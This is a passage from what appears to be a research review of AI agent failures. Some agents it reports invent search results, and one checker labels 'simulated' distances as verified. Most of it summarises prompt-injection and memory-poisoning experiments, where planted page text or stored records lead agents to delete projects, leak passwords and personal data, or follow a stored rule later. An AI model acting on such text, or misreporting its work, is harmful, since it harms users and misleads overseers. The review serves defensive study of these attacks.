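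The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after a median of another 67% of the run. In 42% of the runs, the first error was a wrong decision the agent made despite having adequate information. In 26%, the agent made something up, such as a search result it had never obtained. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file location, and the tool then reported success. In another 11%, the first error was a misread or dropped observation.

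In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent that was supposed to check an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

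These percentages may overstate how careless the agents were. The annotator knew that each run had failed and what the mistake was, so the contradicting line was easy to recognize. The agent encountered that line among many others, most of which were consistent with what it had already assumed.

Agents that noticed a problem didn't fully correct it either. They responded in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the mistaken state, and none removed all of it. In Magentic-One, the lead agent keeps a progress log that can show when the team is stuck in a loop. The lead agent then writes a new plan, which changes the next action but keeps the belief that caused the loop. For example, if the agent wrongly believes that a museum lists its ticket prices on its own website, the new plan may use the site's search box instead of the menu, but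 the agent will keep searching the wrong site.

The annotator judged that returning the agent to an earlier point would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The annotator also judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors. In 20 runs, the most direct remedy would have been to record where each claim came from, because a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected most of the invented facts. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any task with these remedies, but later trials test several of them.

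The findings also provide little evidence about errors that are hard to undo, because the agents didn't change any shared or outside system in 92 of the 95 runs.

### Failures that the harness produced

Some failures blamed on agents began in the software around them. In the content-filter crashes mentioned earlier, the model provider rejected a request from the lead agent, and the harness then issued its own final answer. Wang and colleagues noticed these crashes while reading the Magentic-One runs. A text search of the full collection found them in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the 126 runs of the other main system. Of the 26 runs with crashes, 25 ended with an answer from the harness.

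The collection's annotators blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of those 25 runs, most often the web surfer. Researchers use these labels to test programs that identify the agent responsible for a failure, so a program could score well by blaming the web surfer for a rejected request.

More than half of the 29 Magentic-One runs in the annotated sample ended in a crash. The agents had usually made an error before the crash, and some of these runs might have failed anyway, but crashing ended any chance to recover. Early stops therefore partly explain the absence of full corrections.

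### Why one study finds frequent recovery and the other finds none

The two studies sampled different errors. Duan and colleagues counted every error they found in both successful and failed runs. Wang and colleagues took only failed runs and followed the earliest error whose effects led to the failure. An error that the agent had fully repaired couldn't have caused the failure, so selecting errors this way almost guarantees a recovery rate near zero.

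Agents correct some of their errors even in runs that eventually fail. In Duan and colleagues' study, agents corrected an average of 37.8% of their errors in failed runs, compared with 71.9% in successful ones. Wang and colleagues also saw such corrections. In 11 of their runs, the step that people had labelled as decisive came before the point where Wang and colleagues placed the start of the failure. Most of those earlier steps were real errors that the agents repaired before a different error ruined the run.

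A sample of failures also can't show whether unused evidence separates failed runs from successful ones, because successful runs might contain just as much of it. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents, so they can compare the two. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

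That gap may be exaggerated. In a failed run, a response counted only if it came before the run became unrecoverable, which was typically one step after the decisive error. Successful runs had no cut-off, so their agents had longer to respond. The runs also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in a terminal, where a failed command often produces an explicit message. Websites give less consistent feedback.

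In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its steps after the point of no return fixing a problem it had misdiagnosed, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

### Errors that stay hidden

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by restarting them inside their own failed runs. The study used the 184 tasks of MYPCBENCH, the replica of one invented user's computer, and collected 619 failures from six models. For each failure, annotators marked the step where the error began and removed unrelated earlier mistakes. The harness then replayed the run to a point 0 to 25 steps after the error and handed control back to the model, with the record of the run as its history.

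GPT-5.5 completed the task from 21.7% of these restarts, Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7% and Kimi K3 from 12.0%. The three smaller open models stayed below 5%. These rates are not comparable with the 54.8% in ReInBench, because every restart came from a run the model had already failed. GPT-5.5 had failed only 27 of the 184 tasks, so those tasks were probably difficult. It also had to finish the whole task to count as recovered, while ReInBench requires only the repair of one error.

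Recovery depended heavily on the kind of error. Slips such as misplaced clicks caused 19% of the failures but accounted for 33 of the 48 recoveries when the model restarted right after the error. A slip is usually visible on the next screen. No model recovered from a flawed plan without help, because the screen can look normal while the agent follows the wrong plan. Of the other errors, such as misread pages, flawed plans and stopping too early, 60% became apparent only at the final step. The quick recoveries in ReInBench may therefore be largely recoveries from slips.

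In one task, an agent had to review a user's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real automatic payments and invented charges in their place. About 50 steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post on another site. Correcting the post on the screen would have left the memo wrong and the real payments unread. Hu and colleagues call such repairs "symptom patching". When the error lay in an earlier application, agents never returned to it in 67% of attempts, and none of those attempts succeeded.

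Hu and colleagues repeated every restart with hints to find out what held the models back. For the three strongest models together, the recovery rate was 18.0% without a hint, 24.3% with a hint that an earlier error existed, and 36.8% with a hint that also gave the error's location and type. Finding the error was thus a bigger obstacle than suspecting one. Repairing the damage was difficult too, since the models still failed more than 60% of the time with the most detailed hint.

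Recovery also became rarer as more steps passed after the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 29% of restarts immediately after the error, 18% after 20 steps and none after 25. The harness kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, and Hu and colleagues think a key reason for the drop to zero is that the relevant screenshot was lost. However, the evidence for a sudden drop is weak because Opus 4.8 had few restarts at these points, with 2 recoveries in 11 at 20 steps and 0 in 7 at 25. If its chance of recovery had stayed at 18%, it would still have failed all seven about a quarter of the time. Across all six models, only 5 of 247 restarts at 20 steps led to recovery, so the overall rate could not have fallen much further.

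*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery more strictly by taking successful runs, pushing the agent off course partway through, and checking whether it returned the computer to its earlier state. The check replayed the rest of the original actions to see whether they still completed the task, which can expose a changed file that a screenshot wouldn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom restored the earlier state unless instructed to. The instruction raised the average restoration rate across the models tested by about 18 percentage points.

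An agent can finish its task without restoring anything, and Duan and colleagues would count that as a recovery. The difference between finishing the task and restoring files matters to someone whose files the agent overwrote along the way.

### Types of failure in different settings

How far these findings apply to web agents depends partly on whether they fail for the same reasons as other agents. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, compared four settings in a benchmark called HORIZON. They lengthened tasks by adding or combining subtasks, collected 3,132 runs, and had a language model sort the 1,995 failures into seven categories.

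Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary subtask or doing things in the wrong order, made up 74.9% of failures on websites, 79.3% in databases and 94.9% with simulated robot arms. They made up only 36.7% in operating-system tasks, where misunderstood instructions (25.9%), environment problems (17.3%) and limited memory (15.1%) were also common. On websites, environment problems came second at 11.3%. In one web failure, the agent read the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, and then kept navigating as if it still had to find the total.

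The failures differ between settings partly because the models differ. The database and robot failures all came from a GPT model, while those on websites and operating systems also included failures from a Claude model. It is unclear which models these were, because they are listed as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in the text but as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the captions of the failure charts. All four are old models as of December 2026.

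One category, "history error accumulation", covers early mistakes that later steps build on. It accounts for 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere. These low figures can't show how often errors spread through a run, because each failure seems, from the percentages, to have received only one label, even though the categories can overlap. If an agent started with a bad plan and followed it for 40 steps, for example, the failure would count as a planning error.

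### Language models as annotators

Reading thousands of long runs takes a lot of work, so most of these studies used language models for at least part of it. Wang and colleagues used only Claude, with a separate instance for each run, and did not measure how well its records agree with those of human annotators. As a partial check, the step where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of runs, but this tests only the error's location. Nobody has checked the figures on unused evidence against human labels. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records.

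Other groups had people review what the models wrote. For ReInBench, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash annotated each run separately, and three researchers then checked every annotation. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a draft, which two people reviewed independently. The reviewers' agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). However, both started from the same draft, so if it missed an error or gave a plausible but wrong explanation, they could easily have accepted the same mistake without lowering their agreement.

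Wang, Bai and colleagues compared the model's labels for HORIZON with a person's on only 40 failures and got a kappa of 0.84. Two people who independently labelled 40 failures reached only 0.61. The model may have matched one annotator's habits, so its high score doesn't prove that the categories are clear.

A model that annotates runs may also share weaknesses with the agents it studies. If both tend to accept a confidently worded summary without checking the page it describes, the annotator will miss the same errors as the agent, and the study will undercount them. Wang and colleagues required their annotator to cite a specific step or line for each event, so readers can check individual claims against the record. They counted content-filter crashes with a text search, so that count doesn't need the same check.

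## Sandbox experiments with hostile text on web pages

Nobody was trying to make the agents fail in those annotated runs. In an injection experiment, researchers write text meant to make an agent act against its user's interests, place it on a replica of a website so that no real person is harmed, and record what the agent does.

### How researchers build an injection experiment

Each experiment needs a legitimate task, a page that the attacker can partly write, a goal that the user never set, and a way to check whether the agent achieved that goal. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used replicas of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The user's tasks were simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to a reported software problem. Like any member, the attacker could write posts and comments but couldn't change the page's layout or edit other people's words.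 The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project, giving a stranger access to it and changing the email address on the user's account. After each run, a program checked the final state of the site, such as whether the project still existed. A language model also read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had left the user's task at any point.

Evtimov and colleagues limited the attacker in response to earlier work. They describe experiments from 2024 in which pop-ups misdirected agents, although a person would have known to ignore them. They object that attackers usually can't add pop-ups or form fields to someone else's site. An attacker who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor without hijacking an agent. Comments and posts are therefore the more realistic threat on trusted sites, though an agent that searches the open web may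 also reach pages an attacker fully controls.

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, connected replicas of a forum, a file-sharing service and a chat program to a virtual computer, so that a hostile post could lead the agent to harm the user's machine. They combined nine user tasks, such as installing software, with 24 attacker goals and varied the wording of each pair to get 864 cases. Each attacker goal was to copy private files to a website, alter or delete data, or stop the computer from working properly.

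### Diversion and completion

An agent can follow a hostile instruction for a step or two without completing the attacker's goal. In the experiments by Evtimov and colleagues, the planted text diverted OpenAI's o1 from the user's task in 86% of cases, but o1 completed the attacker's goal in only 17%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54% and 4%. The researchers call this "security by incompetence", because the agents often tried to do what the attacker asked and failed.

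Later work doesn't always distinguish the two measures. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites the same experiments for attack success rates between 16% and 86%, which is the range for diversion. The range for completion was 0% to 17%.

Suppose hostile text diverts an agent in 60 of 100 runs, and the agent finishes the attacker's task in 15 of those 60, or a quarter. If the task takes six steps and any error ends it, the compounding formula gives a success rate of about 79% per step. A better model that is diverted just as often but gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 74% of the attacks it starts, raising completed attacks from 15 to 44 per 100 runs. The developer would have to cut diversions from 60 to about 20 to bring completed attacks back down to 15.

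The first agent could still have done harm in the 45 runs it left unfinished. It might have made a private project public before it got stuck, and it may never have returned to the user's task.

Two other studies allow the same comparison. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) built an attacking program that adapts its text to the agent, and ran each attack five times. Liao and colleagues inspected the outcomes of 50 of their cases by hand, with the agent starting from the beginning of the task. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

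| Study | Model | Diverted | Completed the attack | Completed, of those diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 4% | 7% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | o1 | 86% | 17% | 19% |
| Syros and colleagues, forum | GPT-4o | 80% | 47% | 58% |
| Syros and colleagues, forum | GPT-4.1 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Liao and colleagues, 50 cases | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 50% | 78% |
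| Liao and colleagues, 50 cases | Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 83% | 97% |
| Liao and colleagues, 50 cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Figures from different studies aren't comparable, because the tasks and attacks differ. The last three rows can be compared with each other, since the models faced the same cases (46 of the 50 for Opus 4.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reached the hostile text in 15 of its 50 runs, and in another seven it started the attacker's task but couldn't finish. Only three Opus 4.5 runs ended in either of these ways. No Opus 4.6 runs did, and the attack success rate fell because the model recognized the planted text as an attack in 25 runs and kept to the user's task. So greater ability made the attacks more successful until the model also got better at spotting them. The 83% for Opus 4.5 doesn't apply to all 864 cases, because these 50 were the ones where attacks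 had worked best against earlier agents.

Ability doesn't explain every difference between the models. On the forum, GPT-4.1 finished every attack it began. GPT-4o began more attacks but often dropped the attacker's task partway and returned to the user's, especially when the next action was irreversible, such as deleting an account. This is a form of self-recovery. With only 15 runs per model, though, the difference could be partly chance.

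The harness also affects how often an agent completes an attack. On a code-sharing site, again with GPT-4o, the browser-use harness completed 3 of the 11 attacks it began, while the Agent-E harness completed 7 of 9. In Agent-E, one component plans and another operates the browser, reporting back only whether each step succeeded. Syros and colleagues point out that once an attacker has diverted the browser component, the planner can't see what that component is doing and so can't intervene.

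### Why published rates differ so much

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested four agents, including OpenAI's Operator and browser-use, against nine types of attack and reported success rates of 80% to 100%. The effects included turning on the user's camera, stealing passwords, copying local files, posting in the user's name and stopping the agent from working. In *INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, attacks on a range of models succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average.

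These two figures measure different things. Shapira and colleagues tested whether each kind of harm was possible, using text written to look like helpful guidance for the agent's task. Some of their attacks also needed favourable conditions. The camera attack, for instance, works only if the agent runs in the user's own browser and the user has already given some site permission to use the camera. Their rates show what a careful attacker can do to a suitable target, but they are a poor guide to how often a typical hostile comment works.

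An attack is also more likely to succeed if its goal resembles the user's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, ran 3,168 simulations in a replica of an online shop, using two open-source agents, browser-use and NanoBrowser, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 1,872 of them, the hostile text was in content that customers or sellers can write, such as reviews and product descriptions. In the others, the researchers altered the user's request for comparison. Attacks through page text succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

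In a separate test, they varied how close the attacker's goal was to the user's. When the text promoted a product from the category the user was shopping for, the attack worked 71% of the time on browser-use and 79% on NanoBrowser. With a product from another category, it worked 31% and 28% of the time. When the goal wasn't a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%. The success rate in a benchmark therefore depends heavily on which goals its designers choose. Knowing the user's task also helps the attacker. In experiments by Evtimov and colleagues, text that mentioned the task diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% of cases, compared with 32% for generic text.

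The number of tries also makes a large difference to the reported success rate. For their main results, Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded. By this measure, attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 43% of cases. The average success rate for a single run could be from 14%, if each successful attack worked in only one of its three runs, to 43%, if it worked in all three.

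According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, so a formula that assumes independence would badly overstate the risk here.

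In most benchmarks, the attack text is fixed in advance, but a real attacker can revise it. Syros and colleagues built a program that watches the agent do its usual task and notes which parts of the pages the agent reads. The program then chooses a place where ordinary users can post, drafts a text and tests the model's response. If the attack fails, the program determines whether the agent ignored the text or never saw it, and changes the wording or the location accordingly. On three replica sites, the resulting texts achieved the attacker's goal in 26 of 30 runs, compared with 6 of 30 for the fixed text from Evtimov and colleagues.

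That comparison favours the adaptive program, because Syros and colleagues chose goals it had already achieved at least once. The agents also had no dedicated defences against injection. The study's headline figure of 44 distinct attacks equals the number of successful runs in the main experiments, not the number of different methods. Many of those runs pursued the same goal on the same site.

Studies also disagree about which failures to count as resistance. If an agent can't fill in a form, its failure to give away a card number there doesn't show that it is secure. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired every attack with a harmless task that required the same actions, and excluded cases in which the agent failed at both. In its tests of six harnesses and seven models, GPT-4o resisted 84% of attacks in the Agent-E harness but only 43% in Skyvern 2.0. These figures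 include attacks in which the user was malicious, but they show that resistance depends on the harness as well as the model.

Some researchers assume an attentive user when they count successful attacks. Liao and colleagues treated an attack on Operator as blocked whenever the product warned of an injection or asked for confirmation during the attacker's task. The attack success rate was 7.6% on that assumption and 31% if the user approved everything.

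The measured attack rate also depends on the judge. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged 19.6% of runs compromised, while a simpler automatic check found 15.4%. Hostile text can disrupt the user's tasks even when attacks rarely succeed. In the same study, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when hostile text was present.

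### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the strongest models of December 2026, and developers' own tests suggest that newer ones resist attacks much better. In August, OpenAI reported that malicious instructions in emails, web pages, files and other outside content succeeded against its three GPT-5.6 models in 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates are averages over OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance that an attack will reach a particular user.

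Anthropic says that in its tests of agents' safety, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. None of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded, The Decoder reports, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, and real attackers won't choose their attacks at random.

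The outside evidence is less encouraging, but it concerns other models. In November, Wu and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded 14% of the time against Google's computer-use agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 17% against Anthropic's with Claude Haiku 4.5. Syros and colleagues' adaptive program succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, but they used it only on agents running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against Opus 5 or GPT-5.6.

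### When the agent meets the hostile text

Researchers can start an agent at the hostile text or make it navigate there. Wang, Li and colleagues compared four starting points for browser-use on a shopping task. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started from the shop's homepage and 97.2% of runs that started at the planted text. After reviewing the runs, they suggest that agents starting from the homepage often failed before reaching the text. If the text was equally effective once the agent reached it, the agent must have reached it in about 73% of the homepage runs. A more reliable agent would reach the text more often and so fall for more attacks.

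Liao and colleagues found that attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 100% of 50 selected cases when the agent started at the hostile text, but in only 50% when it had to start from the beginning. Some decline was likely because they had selected these cases for their high success rates when the agent started at the text. In 15 of the 25 cases where the attack no longer worked, the agent got lost before reaching the text. In the other ten, it reached the text but ignored it or couldn't finish the attacker's task.

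Both experiments change where the agent starts but not where the hostile text appears. None of the studies described here moves a hostile sentence from, say, step 5 to step 40 while keeping the rest of the run the same, so they can't show whether agents become easier to divert as a run goes on. A long record of work on the user's task might keep the agent focused, or it might push the original request so far back that a new instruction has more influence. The second possibility is plausible because some agents in the experiments with long histories of unrelated tasks continued the most recent task. Hostile text can also affect the agent many steps after the agent reads it, or even in a later session, and testing for these delayed effects requires a different kind of experiment.

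### Pages that mislead without giving orders

Wu and colleagues also tested deceptive pop-ups, advertisements, preselected options and form fields for information the task doesn't require. Across the six harnesses and seven models, these designs led to the harmful action in 35% of cases, compared with 34% for planted instructions. Against the Google and Anthropic agents, they worked better than planted instructions, at 26% and 22%. Claude Opus 4.5, however, took the harmful action in 36% of cases with planted instructions but only 23% with deceptive designs.

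*When Bots Take the Bait* treats such pages as social engineering, the kind of deception fraudsters use on people. One attack that Syros and colleagues found combines social engineering with prompt injection. GPT-4o hesitated when the text directly instructed it to reveal the user's password. But when the text sent it to a fake sign-in page that appeared to be a verification step in its task, it entered the username and password in four of five runs.

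False claims in images can also mislead agents. Wang, Li and colleagues asked agents to choose among three packs of Diet Pepsi. With the original images, the agents chose the 15-pack 10% of the time. When the researchers added false promotional claims to the 15-pack's image and changed nothing else, the agents chose it 77% of the time. When the page also showed a low rating for the 15-pack, they chose it 23% of the time. The researchers didn't test the original images with ratings, so it isn't clear how much the false claims still influenced the agents when the low rating was shown.

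Contradictory information on a page can protect some agents. Another test used a malicious review meant to get an order cancelled. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded 56% of the time when the review's star rating matched its negative tone, but 19% when the rating was positive. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 86% of the time with either rating. This protection is limited because whoever writes a review also sets its rating and can make the two match.

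### Whether the harm differs from an ordinary error

Wu and colleagues also tested pages without hostile text, to see how much of the harm the text caused. These pages still offered a way to do something harmful, such as a credit card field in a task about choosing a course, but no text urged the agent to use it. Agents often used it anyway. In the tests of prompt injection, the SeeAct harness took the harmful action in 50.0% of cases without hostile text and 49.4% with it. In the tests of deceptive design, the text-reading version of browser-use did so in 41.3% of cases without hostile text and 36.3% with it. Wu and colleagues argue that an obvious attack sometimes alerts the model, whereas an unnecessary field looks like part of the form.

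In these cases the attack closely resembles an ordinary error, in which the agent fills in a field without checking whether the task requires it. Some of the outcomes that such a benchmark counts as successful attacks would therefore have happened without an attacker. This matters less when the attacker's goal is very different from the task. An agent asked to add a thumbs-up is very unlikely to delete the whole project by accident, so the planted text must have caused almost every deletion in that experiment.

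A successful attack can be harder to notice than an ordinary error, because a user who receives the right product has little reason to check whether the agent also sent their address to a stranger. In the shop simulations, attacks aimed at the user achieved their goal in about 50% of runs but disrupted the user's task in only 19%. In at least 31% of runs, the agent did what the attacker wanted and still completed the user's task, which Wang, Li and colleagues call "stealthy parasitism".

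Attacks can also harm people who never used the agent. Those aimed at sellers, such as attacks that distorted reviews or cancelled orders, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs. They disrupted the user's task more often, in 35% to 39% of runs, so the user was more likely to notice something wrong. The seller sees only a cancelled order, with nothing to show that a planted review caused it.

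## Experiments on text that persists in context and memory

In most of those attacks, the agent did the harm in the same run in which it read the hostile text. Text from a page, whether or not an attacker wrote it, can also affect an agent long after the page has closed. For this to happen, the text has to enter the agent's record, stay there, reach the model again at a later step (retrieval) and change what the model does (use).

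To affect later steps within a single context, page text mainly has to enter the record and be used by the model, since it stays there until the harness trims it. If the harness has the run summarized, the text also has to make it into the summary. The model reads the whole summary, so any page text in it automatically reaches the next steps.

Text can be lost at any stage of persistent memory. Either the agent saves notes with a memory tool, or a separate program reads the session and extracts what seems worth keeping. In a later session, the harness typically searches the saved entries for those that resemble the new request and shows the model only the best matches. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a saved statement may never be retrieved if other memories match the user's requests better.

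### How a page's claim becomes the agent's own conclusion

Suppose an agent comparing fares reads on a reseller's page that the airline's own site charges a $30 booking fee. When the context fills up, the model writes in its summary: "Decision: book through the reseller, because the airline's site adds a fee." The page is no longer in the context, so in later steps the model sees the claim as the reason for a decision it has already made. Nothing in the context shows that the claim, which may be false, came from a company with an interest in the sale.

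Instructions for writing summaries can encourage this. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the summary prompt from OpenAI's Codex harness. The prompt calls for progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps, but not the source of each statement. The harness then presents the summary as the work of another language model and tells the agent to build on it.

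Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined failed runs that had used a popular summarizing method. They traced 83% of the failures to an action that carried out a particular entry in the summary, and most of those entries had no support in anything the environment had returned. Agents working from a summary will also carry out its entries in successful runs, so the 83% doesn't prove that summaries caused the failures. The lack of support is stronger evidence of a problem, because it means the model had added its own reasoning to the record of what happened.

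Summaries can also lose the user's limits. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports a test in which summarizing programs kept an average of only 17% of user constraints. In another test, on programming tasks, replacing old observations with short placeholders worked as well as summarizing them and cost less. The review suggests that constraints are lost because the text is rewritten, not because it is shortened. This is tentative, since the two results come from different tests. If it is correct, a web agent's summary could drop the user's $300 limit but keep the reseller's claim.

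*Compaction Laundering* (2026) found that some open-source coding agents do not preserve which text came from the user when they summarize a conversation. Their harnesses first flatten the conversation into plain text, in a way that allows text from a file or web page to reappear as an instruction from the user. This weakness is in the harness's code, and the harness could check the summary against the user's real messages, which it still has.

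### Memories that go wrong without an attacker

Memory systems also merge and shorten the entries they store, which is called consolidation. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two such systems, mem0 and LangMem, on conversations that mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. She later lost her administrator rights. When the conversation included this change, both systems updated the memory, and the agent refused all 16 requests that depended on her old rights. When the change happened in a session the agent never saw, both systems kept the confident statement that Alice had been promoted to administrator, without indicating how old it was. The agent then granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

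Consolidation can also give a claim more authority than its source had. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this "authority collapse" and tests for it by checking whether a memory keeps the limits on how an agent may use it. The review reports authority collapse in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a development team describes how its code for merging memories rebuilt each entry from a fixed list of fields and silently discarded all others, including the count of past evidence supporting each lesson.

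### How stored mistakes spread to new tasks

An agent's own past work can mislead it too. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store each task with the actions they took, then retrieve the most similar past tasks as examples for the next one. The researchers tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, and none of the agents used the web. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network.

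Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied only the rule for what each agent kept in memory.

| What the agent kept in memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
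| Tasks with a good result, judged against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus examples that had often led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. For the network agent, the difference was three tasks in 1,200, which is too small to be meaningful.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm to "experience-following". The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Similar tasks often have similar answers, so this correlation doesn't show that agents copy their mistakes. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored everything, the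 gap between the two versions widened as the run continued. The agent had been using its stored mistakes as examples, making new mistakes, and storing those too. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the errors pass between separate tasks.

Deleting memories helped only when the judge was reliable. Removing unhelpful examples raised the network agent's accuracy by more than four percentage points when correct answers were used to judge them. When a language model judged the examples, the same rule cut accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it threw out good ones. Deletion can also save a lot of space. The health-records agent reached 42.9% accuracy with 248 stored examples under a rule that also considered how often it had used each one, compared with 38.9% with 1,012 examples and no deletion.

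The last two rows of the table show what an almost perfect filter could achieve, but a web agent on a live site has no answer key to check its work against. An agent that relied on its own judgment to decide what to store would save the failures it mistook for successes as good examples.

### Attackers with access to the memory

Early experiments on hostile memories gave the attacker powers that a web page's author doesn't have. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker wrote records directly into an agent's memory or reference library. The victim's request also had to contain a chosen phrase so that the search would retrieve the hostile records. The attack worked on three kinds of agent, which showed that an attacker can target the retrieval stage, but it did not show how the records would get into the memory.

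Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested an attack called MINJA that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary customer of a service whose users all share one memory. The attacker sends requests that lead the agent to store misleading records, which it later retrieves for someone else. In a simulated web shop, a request for one product could then lead the agent to a different one. On average, across several agents and datasets with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the agent stored the misleading record for 98.2% of the attacker's requests, and 76.8% of victims' requests produced the wrong reasoning.

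These rates can depend on how crowded the memory is. In the main shop and health-records tests, the attacker sent 15 requests and ordinary users sent 50, so the attacker wrote almost a quarter of the new records. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one medical database but stayed near 98% in the shop. A large memory doesn't guarantee protection, because hostile records compete only with others on a similar subject. The attack does require a shared memory or someone else's account, and a web page can't carry it out because it can't send requests as a user.

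Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested two web agents, browser-use and Agent-E, with GPT-4o. They edited the agents' stored working records directly, adding false history to browser-use and extra steps to Agent-E's plan. In the main test, the goal was to make the agents send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. Without defences, edited records and hostile page text each worked more than 80% of the time. They then marked web content as data and added safety rules to the prompt. These defences made page-text attacks on Agent-E much less successful, but the best edits to the stored records still worked 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on browser-use.

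The defences probably failed because they told the agent to distrust outside content, but the altered plan looked like the agent's own work. Agents could resist some altered plans when they had facts to check them against. In a separate test on Agent-E, plans that steered the agent to a particular opinion worked in 94.7% of runs, compared with 18.7% for plans that told it to report a false fact.

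Patlan and colleagues describe their attacker as restricted because it can't change web pages or the user's request. A website owner, however, can easily change a page but would find it hard to edit the agent's files. The experiment shows how agents behave once hostile text is in their plan, but not how often a web page could get it there.

### Attacks that start on a page

In 2026, researchers began testing the whole path from outside content to a later task. In an example from *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user asks an agent a harmless question about a document. The agent answers but also stores a rule hidden in the document. Later, when the user asks it to create a calendar event, the agent follows the rule and invites the attacker's account.

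The stored text doesn't have to be an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a document that describes re-entering a password on a specific outside site as standard procedure for staying on the WiFi network. An agent might save that as company policy.

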